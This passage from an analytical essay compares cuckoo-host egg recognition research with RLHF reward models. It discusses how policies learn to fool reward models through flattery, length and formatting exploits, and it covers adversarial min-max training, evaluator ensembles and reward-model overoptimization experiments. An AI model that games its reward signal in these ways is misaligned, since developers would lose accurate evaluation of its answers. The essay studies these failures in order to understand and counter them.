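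$$2\,\Delta_m^2\,A^3 = \Delta_d\,(1 - A)$$

The mimic's stake is 3 in every row of this table.

| Discriminator's stake | Target's stake | Discriminator's effort | Target's effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.99 | 0 | 57% |
| 2 | No target | 0.49 | 0 | 40% |
| 8 | No target | 0.99 | 0 | 57% |
| 131 | No target | 2.43 | 0 | 90% |
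| 2 | 27 | 0.04 | 2.39 | 90% |

In the first two rows, doubling the discriminator's stake changes how the work is divided but not the accuracy. Without a target, raising the discriminator's stake from 2 to 8 improves accuracy from about 0.40 to 0.57. The conclusion that the discriminator's effort makes no difference therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary reward model. Developers who care more about errors, and put more effort into catching them, get better accuracy, although the returns diminish quickly. A discriminator acting alone needs a stake of 131 to reach 90% accuracy.

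A target with a stake of 27 achieves the same accuracy. In a language model, giving the target a stake would mean rewarding the policy for answers that are easy to verify, such as a proof that a program can check or a claim with a source. But if the discriminator's stake is 2, a target with a stake below about 2.04 makes no effort, so a small reward for checkable answers would change nothing in this model.

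The size of the advantage depends on the assumed costs. The discriminator looks inefficient partly because its costs rise with the square of its effort and the target's do not. If both rose that way, the discriminator's stake would affect accuracy even with a target present. Sheehan and Reeve adopted the squared cost because they concluded that, with a cost proportional to effort, a discriminator with more at stake than the target would make infinite effort. That conclusion appears to be mistaken. The two efforts enter the formula for $A$ in the same way, so the discriminator would take over the target's role at a finite effort, and accuracy would be $\Delta_d/(\Delta_d + \Delta_m)$. The model also leaves out genetic relatedness, even though a host and its chicks are close relatives and the host's body produces the egg's markings.

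A related model suggests that checkable answers may be hard to establish when there is little checking to begin with. *Coevolution of cognitive abilities and identity signals in individual recognition systems* (Miller, Sheehan and Reeve, 2020) considers animals that benefit from recognizing each other. Each animal invests in telling others apart and in being distinctive, and a distinctive face is useful only if others can recognize it. In one example, the two investments have equal costs, and solving the equations gives a stable equilibrium with both at about 2.15 and an unstable one with both at about 0.37. A population that starts with both below 0.37 loses recognition. If the benefit of recognition is reduced to a quarter, recognition cannot persist from any starting point. By analogy, developers may get little from rewarding sources that no one checks, or from rewarding checkers when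 answers contain nothing to check.

### Evolutionary lag or equilibrium

The tug-of-war model describes where evolution should end up, but it doesn't show whether a particular species has got there. The dunnock, a favorite cuckoo host in Britain, lays plain turquoise eggs but accepts the cuckoo's pale brown, heavily spotted ones. According to the lag hypothesis, dunnocks would do better to reject these eggs but haven't yet evolved the ability. According to the equilibrium hypothesis, the advantages and disadvantages of rejecting them already balance, so more time would make no difference.

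*The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites* (Takasu, 1999) shows how an equilibrium could arise. Its basic model has one parasite species and one host species, and each host inherits whether it accepts or rejects foreign eggs. As in the previous section, rejection benefits hosts only when parasites are common enough. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) gives the egg counts behind 19%, the lower end of the break-even range for reed warblers. An accepter keeps 4 eggs in an unparasitized nest and effectively none in a parasitized one, while a rejecter averages 3.6 in an unparasitized nest and 1.75 in a parasitized one.

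In Takasu's model, parasites can breed only in the nests of accepters. As rejecters spread, the parasite population shrinks. Once it falls to the break-even density, rejection stops spreading and the host population settles at a mixture of accepters and rejecters. The share of rejecters is larger when hosts are more abundant, but it never reaches 100% because the parasites would die out first.

The model also shortens the plausible lag. Davies and Brooke had calculated that rejection would take several thousand years to spread, but they held the parasitism rate constant. Takasu let the parasite population change and estimated less than several hundred years. He concludes that most cuckoos and their hosts are probably close to equilibrium, unless their numbers are visibly changing. This assumes that a mutation for rejection has already appeared, but under one version of the lag hypothesis,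 it has not.

When Takasu extends the model to a parasite that uses many host species, nearly every host evolves either complete rejection or none. This fits Davies's data, in which 17 of 58 cuckoo hosts rejected between 26% and 75% of eggs that didn't match their own, compared with only 5 of 51 cowbird hosts. Cowbirds are American brood parasites, and some of them use a wide range of host species. Evolutionary lag can also explain this difference. Cowbirds tend to parasitize more nests than cuckoos do, so rejection might spread quickly once it appears, and few host species would have intermediate rejection rates at any given time.

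The most convincing evidence for lag that Davies cites is Hosoi and Rothstein's analysis of cowbird hosts. Grassland and scrub species with a long history of parasitism reject more often than forest species that cowbirds reached recently. Among the old hosts, those that lose more to parasitism also reject more often. The new hosts show no such relationship, as expected if they have not had time to adapt.

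Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, found a different reason why acceptance might persist. They followed 65 cases of parasitism among great reed warblers in Japan, including 14 they created by moving real cuckoo eggs. The birds accepted the egg in 26 cases. Of the females whose plumage they could check, 13 of 19 with juvenile tail feathers accepted the egg, compared with 9 of 30 without. Juvenile feathers usually mark a bird in its first breeding season, so acceptance seems to be mainly a beginner's mistake.

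Lotem and colleagues suggest that a young female has to learn how much her own eggs vary, or she might throw out an unusual one. If a cuckoo lays in her nest while she is learning, she may include its egg in her template and accept similar eggs for life. A long learning period can still be worthwhile when parasitism is rare. A slowly spreading gene alone doesn't easily explain the result, since it gives no reason for acceptance to depend on age. But the age categories are imperfect, and learning doesn't obviously account for the 9 apparently older birds that accepted.

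In *Coevolution of an avian host and its brood parasite*, Servedio and Lande model the eggs of both species evolving along with the host's rejection rule. The model reaches a stable equilibrium with imperfect mimicry and fairly weak host defenses, but the cuckoo's egg usually evolves faster than the host's response, so they find support for both hypotheses. Davies also expects a mixture of the two in nature. More recently, *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* still lists both as possible reasons why hosts accept poorly matched eggs.

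Suppose a reward model keeps overrating flattery. If the correction is lagging because developers have not yet found the problem or collected enough judgments to fix it, another round of labeling should produce a lasting improvement. The model should also be better defended against long-known exploits than new ones, and how well it is defended against a new exploit should have little to do with how much harm that exploit causes.

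At equilibrium, developers spend about as much on reducing flattery as it is worth to them. A one-time labeling campaign would reduce flattery for a while, but new preference data would then contain fewer examples of it, and correcting it would seem less urgent. Flattery would return when spending went back to normal. It would stay lower only if correcting it had fewer drawbacks, for example if checking were cheaper or fewer good answers were wrongly marked down.

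Lotem's explanation also suggests that a new reward model may learn to treat flattery as normal if flattering answers are common in its early training data, much as a young warbler learns to treat a cuckoo egg as one of her own. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, but cleaner early data might. A frozen reward model cannot approach an equilibrium, and its errors persist because nothing corrects them.

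### Simulations with evolving receivers

Equations like Takasu's reduce recognition to a choice between accepting and rejecting. Simulations can model in more detail the receiver, the animal that judges the signal, and can reveal errors that no one deliberately built in.

In the early 1990s, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used small artificial neural networks as signal receivers. In one experiment, described in India Environment Portal's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, the input represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of the output represented a female's response. A procedure modeled on natural selection adjusted the networks. Enquist and Arak argued that recognition systems inevitably have "hidden preferences", strong responses to signals they never evolved to recognize, and that these could drive the evolution of extravagant ornaments and symmetrical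 patterns. *Conflict, Receiver Bias and the Evolution of Signal Form* (Arak and Enquist, 1995) models how conflicts of interest affect the cost and form of signals.

Hidden preferences are a close biological counterpart to a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. Training constrains the scores of answers like those in the data, but the scores of other answers depend on how the network happens to generalize. Policy optimization then searches for the answers with the highest scores.

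The evidence for the specific preferences is weaker. *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* argues that simple networks may not respond to exaggerated signals as real animals do, and so can't establish general principles of perception. *hidden preferences* extended the work on symmetry with fewer assumptions and found that the networks actually preferred uniform patterns. But real birds do have some similar preferences. Davies cites experiments in which herring gulls preferred a model egg to one of their own because it was slightly larger and more finely speckled. Cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs, so a cuckoo's best egg may not be a perfect copy.

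*Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational* (Norrström, Getz and Holmgren, 2007) simulated both sides over hundreds of thousands of generations. ("Saltational" means in sudden jumps.) One can think of the exploiters as insects choosing plants to lay eggs on. The insect is the receiver of the plant's signal, and a poorly defended plant gains by resembling a well-defended one. Each insect is a neural network with two inputs, six hidden units and one output. Each plant has one of three fixed levels of defense and a signal made up of two numbers between 0 and 1, such as the concentrations of two scents. Signals and network weights mutate, and both sides reproduce according to their success.

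At first, the insects split into a generalist lineage and two specialist ones. The undefended plants' signals then moved toward those of the best-defended plants, which moved away in turn, while the insects kept adjusting to tell them apart. This continued until the defended plants' signals could move no further, either because they had reached their limits or because they were trapped between two groups of mimics. Once the signals coincided, selection no longer maintained the insects' ability to discriminate. Random mutations destroyed it within several hundred generations, and the insects attacked everything. Eventually, some defended plants' signals drifted far enough from those of their mimics for discrimination to benefit the insects again, and the cycle restarted.

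Norrström and colleagues report one main set of parameters and do not know how widely the pattern holds. The populations were small, with about 50 plants and 8 to 53 insects, so chance had a large effect. The signal also had only two dimensions, so defended plants could easily run out of ways to escape. As they note, a higher-dimensional space would give these plants more ways to escape, although slow adaptation could still trap them. Text can vary in far more ways than two scents can, so such limits seem less likely to end the chase in language models.

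Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, got a more stable result with digital predators and prey, which were short computer programs that copied themselves with mutations. Half of the prey were poisonous, a quarter were harmless, and a quarter were harmless but could evolve to look like another class. Predators could evolve instructions to attack only prey that looked a certain way. The researchers ran 30 populations at each poison level for about 4,200 generations.

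At poison levels below 0.2, where eating a poisonous animal did a predator relatively little harm, predators seldom evolved to avoid them. At 0.4 and above, predators evolved to avoid them in every population. Potential mimics then evolved to look poisonous, but the predators kept using appearance as a cue, and the share of mimics stabilized. Mimicry did make discrimination harder to evolve, since it evolved at lower poison levels in runs without mimicry. Some mimicry persisted even when a disguise worked only 10% of the time. At poison levels of 0.3 and above, mimics imitated poisonous prey about 30–40% as often as they did with a perfect disguise.

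The simulation's design explains part of this stability. It fixed the proportions of the three classes at birth, so there were always enough poisonous prey for predators to benefit from heeding the cue. Poisonous prey couldn't change their appearance to escape their mimics, and predators couldn't evolve finer distinctions than the available classes. A reward model might get similar protection from a fixed share of trusted examples in every round of training, but the simulation does not test this.

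Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020), in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, removed some of these restrictions. In their simulation, prey signals can vary continuously, and a predator avoids any signal within a certain distance of a reference point. With only toxic prey, predators and prey settled on a common warning signal. With only edible prey, the prey kept evolving toward the region that predators avoided, and the predators kept moving it. With both kinds, the system cycled. A warning signal emerged, edible mimics copied it until avoiding it no longer benefited predators, and predators then stopped avoiding it. Predators largely kept mimics from gaining protection when the avoided region was small, but mimics succeeded when it was very large.

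These simulations do not establish that cuckoos and their hosts go through such cycles. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, which models parasites that retaliate against hosts, notes that researchers still debate whether host–parasite systems cycle. In its model, cycles tend to occur only when rejecting eggs reduces the host's fitness less than raising the parasite's chick does; otherwise, hosts accept the eggs.

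### Adversarial training as a min–max game

In adversarial training, one model learns to withstand inputs that an opponent chooses in order to fool it. Applied to a reward model $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and a policy $\pi$, one version is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

where $D$ is a collection of answers that people have judged to be good, and scores must stay within a fixed range. The policy tries to raise its scores. The reward model tries to lower them relative to the scores of the good answers. If the policy's answers become indistinguishable from those in $D$, the difference is zero and the reward model has nothing more to learn from the comparison.

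Perfect mimicry would defeat a host, since a perfectly matched egg still hatches into a cuckoo, but it could be a success for a developer, because an answer that matches a good answer in every respect is a good answer. However, the policy's answers may match good ones only in the features that the reward model detects. The policy could then reproduce the tone and structure of correct answers but get the facts wrong.

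The game is also simpler than the biological models. It is zero-sum, and effort doesn't reduce either side's payoff. In Sheehan and Reeve's model, each player's effort lowers its own payoff, which is why accuracy can settle well short of perfect.

Nothing guarantees that training will find the solution to a min–max game. Suppose that $\theta$ measures how much more flattering the policy's answers are than they should be, with negative values for answers that are too curt, and that $\phi$ is now a single number for how much the reward model overrates flattery. Let the policy maximize the product $\theta\phi$ and the reward model minimize it. The solution is $\theta = \phi = 0$. If both sides take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the updates are

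$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\phi, \qquad \phi_{\text{new}} = \phi - \eta\,\theta$$

If the reward model overrates flattery, the policy becomes more flattering. The reward model then starts to penalize flattery and goes too far, the policy becomes curt, and the reward model starts to favor flattery again. With $\eta = 0.1$, a full cycle takes about 63 rounds. Each round also multiplies the two sides' distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so after 100 rounds they are 64% further away than when they started, although each step was an improvement against the opponent's last position.

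A penalty for drift can reverse the outward spiral, whereas smaller steps only slow it. If the policy also loses $0.1\,\theta^2$ for moving away from zero, the path spirals inward, and the distance falls by roughly 40% over 100 rounds. The KL penalty in RLHF could have a similar damping effect, though real models have billions of parameters and no such simple geometry.

Forgetting can also produce cycles. Suppose a policy learns to write overlong answers, and developers retrain the reward model until it penalizes them. The policy switches to flattery, so the newest answers are short and flattering. If developers now retrain only on these, nothing in the data preserves the penalty for length, and changes that help the reward model detect flattery may weaken it. The policy can then return to long answers. The insects in the simulation by Norrström and colleagues similarly lost their discrimination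 once selection stopped maintaining it.

The remedy depends on whether the reward model can handle both exploits at once. If it can, keeping old examples in the training data should prevent the cycle. If it only has the capacity to guard against one, the policy can always switch to the other. Keeping old data won't solve that problem, but a larger reward model or an additional cue might.

Some birds seem to keep defenses they no longer need. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* discusses the traditional prediction that hosts should lose the ability to reject foreign eggs once parasitism ends, which would let parasites return later. Hosts should lose this ability only if it harms them, for example by leading them to throw out their own eggs in unparasitized nests, and only one study has reported blackbirds making that error. If the defense does almost no harm, it can persist and permanently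 prevent parasites from returning. Retraining a reward model, by contrast, can overwrite a useful penalty even when keeping it would have done no harm.

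## Field experiments on how hosts detect foreign eggs

The models above reduce an egg to a single number, its mismatch with the host's template. A real egg can differ from the host's own in background color, brightness, and the size, contrast and position of its markings, and a bird may respond to only some of these differences. Biologists find out which differences matter by putting foreign eggs into nests and recording which ones the birds remove.

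### Working out a bird's rule from its choices

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, used this method on three species of small warbler in southern Zambia. The local brood parasite is the cuckoo finch (*Anomalospiza imberbis*), whose chicks usually outcompete all of the host's own. The researchers replaced one egg in a nest with one from another female of the same host species, as a stand-in for the parasite's. They counted the new egg as accepted if it was still there three days later, and as rejected if it had gone while the rest of the clutch remained.

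They also measured how the two females' eggs differed. From the light that each shell reflects, they calculated how strongly it would stimulate the color receptors in a bird's eye, including one for ultraviolet. Photographs gave them the size, contrast and spread of the markings. With $x_1, \dots, x_k$ for the differences in each trait, the fitted model has the form

$$P(\text{reject}) = \sigma(a + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)$$

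where $\sigma$ is the same function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. A large weight $b_i$ means that a difference in trait $i$ makes rejection much more likely. With the weights in hand, the researchers could pair real cuckoo finch eggs with random host eggs on a computer and estimate how many of them the hosts would reject.

A biologist running these experiments, like a developer fitting a reward model, infers a judge's standard from its choices. Both can mistake a feature that merely accompanies the real cue for the cue itself. If eggs with larger spots also tend to have darker spots, the biologist may not be able to tell from the host's choices alone whether size or darkness matters.

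Painting eggs lets researchers control what changes. *Discordancy or template based recognition* reports that great reed warblers in Hungary rejected 6 of 19 eggs painted with large dark brown spots. When the researchers instead painted the background brown and left spots of the original color showing, the birds rejected 11 of 13. The paint covered about half of the shell in both cases, so the amount of paint can't explain the difference.

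In the Zambian experiments, the measured egg traits explained between 26% and 44% of the variation in rejection, depending on the species. Some of the remaining variation comes from cues outside the egg, such as the sight of an adult parasite. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, tawny-flanked prinias, one of the same three warbler species, rejected a foreign egg at about 60% of nests after seeing a model of a female cuckoo finch. The rate was about the same after they saw a model of a female bishop, which they didn't seem to tell apart from the parasite, but was only 39% after a model of a male bishop.

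The direction in which a foreign egg differs from the host's own can also matter, and its effect varies among hosts. The American robins readily kept blue eggs, but *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* reports that barn swallows and several other hosts tend to accept brown or reddish ones. The magpies rejected red and blue eggs about equally often, so a model that combines all the traits into a single distance might describe them well but be badly wrong about robins.

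### When a second cue helps

All three Zambian warblers used more than one cue, but the cues differed between species. Cuckoo finches parasitize the first two species in the table at this site. Spottiswoode and Stevens think the third is a former host that won its arms race.

| Host | Foreign eggs rejected | Traits that predicted rejection | Variation between females | Discrimination index | Predicted rejection of real cuckoo finch eggs |
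|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 63 of 125 | Color and three pattern traits, including marking size | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Red-faced cisticola | 33 of 59 | Color, but only when contrast also differed | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |
| Rattling cisticola | 23 of 37 | Color and marking size | 0.46 | 0.37 | No parasite eggs to test |

Variation is the average distance between two females' eggs in a space of ten color and pattern measurements. The discrimination index is the distance that three-quarters of the rejected eggs exceeded, so a low value suggests a more discriminating bird. Prinias have the most varied eggs and seem to discriminate least, while red-faced cisticolas show the opposite pattern. Both would reject about half of the real parasite eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens conclude that varied eggs and fine discrimination are alternative defenses, and that a species that is strong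 in one is under less pressure to improve the other.

The estimate for red-faced cisticolas relies on only seven cuckoo finch eggs. The trade-off may also be partly an artifact, because every foreign egg came from the host's own species, so prinias received more varied eggs than cisticolas did. That alone would raise the distances among the eggs they rejected. Spottiswoode and Stevens tried to avoid this by choosing difficult matches for every species. But dividing each discrimination index by the species' variation gives 0.72 for prinias, 0.74 for red-faced cisticolas and 0.81 for rattling cisticolas, so prinias and red-faced cisticolas hardly differ relative to the eggs they had to judge.

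Prinias rely on the traits in which cuckoo finch eggs differ most consistently from their own, which is consistent with the likelihood-ratio rule. Oddly, there is an exception. Prinia eggs carry fine scribbles that the parasite's eggs lack, but the birds don't seem to use them, according to a University of Cambridge article on the earlier prinia experiments.

How much a second cue adds depends on how far it goes wrong on the same eggs as the first. Suppose that each of $k$ cues separates foreign eggs from the host's own by $d$ standard deviations, and that within each group any two cues have a correlation of $\rho$. The best a host can do is add the cues together, which gives a separation of

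$$d_k = d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With $d = 1$ and a threshold halfway between the two peaks, a host using one cue misclassifies 31% of eggs, and a host using four uncorrelated cues misclassifies 16%. If the correlation between cues is 0.5, the error rate is 26% with four cues and 24% with a hundred, which is no better than with two uncorrelated cues. At a correlation of 1, additional cues don't reduce the error at all. The same limit applies to an ensemble of reward models whose members share errors.

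Warbler eggs carry a lot of information by this standard, because in each of the three species, one egg trait typically accounted for only 1% to 4% of the variation in another.

### Egg signatures

Uncorrelated traits also make an egg harder to forge. If eggs had four independent traits, each with three equally common values, there would be 81 kinds of egg, and a given forgery would match one nest in 81. If the value of any one trait determined the other three, there would be only three kinds, and the forgery would match one nest in three. Biologists call an egg's combination of traits an egg signature if it is constant within one female's clutches but differs between females.

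In *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021) examined museum-style collections of eggs from 25 species of African warbler and weaver. The eggs of host species had less predictable combinations of traits than those of other species, although they did not vary more in each individual trait.

A good signature should also be consistent, because a female whose own eggs vary has to tolerate more variation in a forgery. But among the parasitized species, those with the least predictable combinations were the least consistent within a clutch. Caves and colleagues explain this as they do the trade-off between variety and discrimination: one working defense weakens selection for another. They found no such relationship in unparasitized species, but the contrast between the two groups lost statistical significance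 in some reanalyses, such as when they removed two outlying species or reclassified species that are parasitized elsewhere in Africa.

A signature is tested hardest when the parasite's eggs are, on average, almost perfect copies of the host's. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, studied such a case in the same part of Zambia, where the African cuckoo (*Cuculus gularis*) parasitizes the fork-tailed drongo (*Dicrurus adsimilis*). According to a model of bird vision, a drongo could not distinguish the average background colors of the two species' eggs. The eggs differed in only one measure of pattern, which combined how much of the shell the markings cover and how they are spread. A statistical classifier using color and pattern correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A similar classifier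 correctly identified 87% of cuckoo finch eggs and 73% of prinia eggs.

Drongo eggs, though, vary greatly from one female to another. The background ranges from white to reddish brown, with or without speckles or blotches, and each female lays the same type all her life. Cuckoo eggs cover the same range, but a cuckoo egg that would go unnoticed in one nest stands out in most others.

Lund's team swapped eggs between drongo nests in 114 experiments. The drongos rejected 76 foreign eggs and accepted 38, even though the researchers had picked similar eggs where they could. The overall distance between two patterns predicted rejection better than any fixed set of individual traits, which suggests that a drongo uses whichever traits differ between the foreign egg and its own. The researchers then ran 1,000 random pairings of real cuckoo and drongo eggs through the fitted model, which predicted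 that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. To see how much of this was due to signatures, they replaced every drongo egg with the average drongo pattern and every cuckoo egg with the average cuckoo pattern, and predicted rejection dropped to 35.9%.

The 93.7% rejection rate is a prediction based on 28 independent cuckoo eggs and a model that explains about 30% of the variation in the drongos' behavior. There are two reasons to suspect it is too high. First, 17.3% of drongo nests contained a cuckoo egg when the team checked them. If these were only the 6.3% of eggs that had escaped rejection, cuckoos must have laid about 2.7 eggs for every drongo nest, though some of the eggs were probably still awaiting rejection, which would reduce this figure. Second, Lund and colleagues calculate that a female cuckoo would fledge about one chick every four years, or two in her life. That would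 barely replace her and a mate even if every fledgling survived to breed, yet the species is still fairly common. They suggest that immigration from areas with less well-defended drongos may sustain the local population.

The figure for uniform eggs may also be too high. A drongo that rejected 36% of eggs almost identical to its own would presumably throw out many of its own too, but the drongos lost one of their own eggs in only 6 of the 114 experiments. So the exact percentages are doubtful, but there is probably still a large gap between them.

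### Evaluators with signatures

A developer could try something similar by judging different prompts with different evaluators, or by keeping some evaluators out of training. This might protect a reward model as egg signatures protect drongos, but the egg experiments can't test that, and there are some reasons to expect less protection.

Cuckoo finches lay without regard to whether their eggs match the nest. A policy, by contrast, reads the prompt before it answers. If one evaluator always judged legal questions and another always judged medical ones, the policy could learn a separate forgery for each. The choice of evaluator would therefore have to be random or otherwise hidden. But if the developer picks one of $m$ evaluators at random, the policy's expected reward is simply their average:

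$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i(x,y)$$

An answer can also combine several exploits by being long, flattering and full of headings. Egg patterns can't be combined this way. An egg cannot be both plain white and heavily blotched, so matching one nest means failing in another. Suppose that five evaluators each overrate a different feature by two points. An answer with all five features gains two points from every evaluator, so using different evaluators hasn't reduced the gain. Variety would help if the evaluators' biases conflicted, for example if some overrated long answers and others overrated short ones.

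A drongo's template matches her own eggs however unusual they are, so her eggs and template can vary together. But whether an answer is good doesn't depend on which evaluator judges it, so the evaluators would need to agree on good answers and differ only in their mistakes.

Withholding an evaluator from training seems more promising, because the policy gets no feedback from it and so is under no direct pressure to score well on it. The withheld evaluator may still miss the same errors as the training evaluator. It also becomes less reliable with use. For example, a developer who picks the best of 20 training runs by its scores is doing best-of-$n$ selection on it.

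### A stored template or the odd egg out

A signature is useful to a drongo only if she can tell which pattern is hers. She might compare each egg with a stored template, or she might need no template and reject the egg that differs from the rest of the clutch. In an ordinary parasitized nest, both rules would lead her to reject the same egg, so researchers have to create nests in which the two rules give different results.

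In the Hungarian experiment, researchers painted all but one egg in each of 30 great reed warbler nests. A bird that rejects the odd egg out should remove the unpainted egg, while a bird that compares eggs with a template of its own should remove painted ones. The warblers threw out painted eggs in 8 nests and the unpainted egg in 4, including 2 nests where they threw out both. No bird in the 25 control nests rejected an egg. In another 9 nests, the researchers painted the whole clutch so that no egg stood out, and the birds still rejected eggs in 3. *Discordancy or template based recognition* concludes that these warblers use both mechanisms, though the numbers are small.

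The odd-egg rule seems to depend on how closely the parasite's eggs resemble the host's. When researchers varied the colors of great reed warbler clutches in *How to spot a stranger's egg*, the birds ejected eggs of the minority color more often only when that color was closer to their own than the majority color was, so the rule made them more likely to throw out the better match. Other hosts may not use the rule. In *Experimental Shifts in Intraclutch Egg Color Variation Do Not Affect Egg Rejection*, making a clutch more or less uniform had no effect on how often the birds rejected a foreign egg. That host's parasite does not mimic its eggs, so the host may have little need to compare them closely.

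The clearest evidence for a template comes from birds that have no eggs of their own to compare with a foreign one. Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put eggs into finished nests before the warblers had laid any. The birds rejected all 12 plain white budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 painted with black spots. But they accepted all 30 eggs from other Oriental reed warblers, at every stage of laying. Their template may describe the species' eggs rather than the individual's. Or, as Yan and colleagues suggest, the birds may accept a close match when they are unsure.

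A host that rejects the odd egg out may reject its own eggs when several cuckoos lay in the same nest, because the host's eggs can end up in the minority. Ranking answers against one another has a similar weakness. If every candidate answer is flattering, the top-ranked one will be too, and recognizing that they are all poor requires an outside standard.

### Where the template comes from

In *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014) gave great reed warblers of known age a foreign egg twice in one nesting attempt, once before the birds had laid and again when the clutch was nearly complete. Of 8 first-time breeders, 7 kept the foreign egg both times. Of 11 older birds, 4 kept the first foreign egg and ejected the second, and none did the reverse. These results fit the idea that warblers learn what their eggs look like in their first season and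 refresh the memory each year. They also agree with what Lotem and colleagues found in Japan. But older birds differ in other ways too, and Moskát and colleagues note that they will have seen more cuckoos.

Learning also carries the risk, described by Lotem and colleagues, that a bird in an already parasitized nest will mistake the parasite's egg for its own. Strausberger and Rothstein (2009), in *Parasitic cowbirds may defeat host defense by causing rejecters to misimprint*, tried to induce this mistake and found that hosts that had laid only one egg accepted cowbird eggs, while most of those with two or more rejected them.

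### Stricter after a foreign egg

Experience can also change the threshold while the template stays the same. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports an experiment on American robins in Illinois, which reject deep blue model eggs about half the time. Some nests first received a model painted like a cowbird egg, beige with brown speckles, and others received one painted like the robin's own. The robins rejected 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs and 2 of 21 robin-like ones. A day later, the researchers removed any model still in the nest and added a deep blue one. Robins that had met the cowbird-like egg rejected 18 of 23 blue eggs, and the others rejected 9 of 20. (The paper gives 1.74 as the odds ratio, but this is the ratio of the two rejection rates. The odds ratio is 4.4.)

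The robins seem to have become stricter in general, not just better at spotting cowbird eggs, because a deep blue egg looks nothing like a speckled beige one. But the second test came only a day after the first and in the same nest, so it doesn't show that the effect lasts until the next clutch.

The effect was larger in grey bushchats, small birds that lay blue eggs and are common cuckoo hosts in Yunnan, China. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that bushchats rejected 1 of 18 blue model eggs when they had met no other foreign egg. Of 11 birds that had already rejected a white egg of another species, 6 also rejected the blue model.

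That group contained only birds that had rejected the white egg, so they might have been stricter to begin with. This can't account for much of the difference, since 14 of 15 bushchats in a separate group also rejected the white egg. Timing is a more serious problem, because the birds that had met a white egg first received the blue one later in incubation, after they had had longer to learn their own clutch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that too few birds kept the white egg to form a comparison group at the same stage.

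Both results fit the threshold theory if the first foreign egg is the evidence that raises $p$. An egg should be better evidence than a passing cuckoo, which might explain why it had a clear effect when the sight of a cuckoo made no significant difference to the Czech great reed warblers.

The robin paper also asks how this kind of learning would affect evolution. In its model, each host breeds twice. Each time, it compares the two largest eggs in the nest, with sizes $z_1$ and $z_2$, and discards the largest with probability

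$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_1 - z_2 - b}{\nu}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b$ is the threshold at which the host discards the egg half the time, and $\nu$ controls how gradually the response changes around it. Size stands in for any visible trait. A host that discards an egg from its first clutch lowers its threshold for the second by $\epsilon(z_1 - z_2)$, so $\epsilon$ measures the strength of learning. Offspring inherit the original threshold and not the learned one. The inherited threshold and the egg sizes of hosts and cowbirds all evolve.

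In the model, moderate learning strengthened the hosts' inherited defense, even though learning might seem to make that defense less necessary. Hosts evolved narrower thresholds and then became stricter still with experience. Cowbird eggs, which started out too large, shrank faster than the hosts' eggs, so mimicry improved. If stricter reward models work the same way, the exploits that survive each tightening will be the ones hardest to tell from good answers.

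The improvement in mimicry appeared when there were 2 female cowbirds for every 100 female hosts, enough to parasitize 20% of nests at 10 eggs per cowbird. But with three or five times as many cowbirds, their eggs became smaller than the hosts', and more learning made the match worse. Very strong learning caused the same overshoot even at 20% parasitism. Hosts were then more likely to discard their own eggs, and the inherited threshold began to widen again.

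The overshoot occurs because the hosts discard only the largest egg, so a cowbird egg that is too small is safe. In nature, hosts would probably start to reject unusually small eggs too, and *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* predicts that mimicry would worsen, fluctuate or stay close depending on how quickly they could do so. A developer who corrects a bias toward long answers with only a penalty for length could run into the same problem, because the penalty doesn't stop the policy from making its answers too short.

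## Optimization experiments against a frozen reward model or ensemble

In an egg experiment, the researcher chooses which forged eggs to show the host. Researchers who study reward models can instead let any outputs that fool the model emerge from optimization. They optimize a policy against the reward model and check whether true quality keeps up with the score. The reward model usually stays frozen, like a host that neither learns nor evolves.

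Measuring true quality with human judges is expensive because each experiment needs so many judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a design that researchers still use. They replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which labeled pairs of answers. They then trained a smaller proxy reward model on those labels and optimized the policy against the proxy alone. The gold model could score as many of the policy's answers as they wanted.

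One of their examples is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment treats those mistaken scores as true quality.

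### The overoptimization curves of 2022

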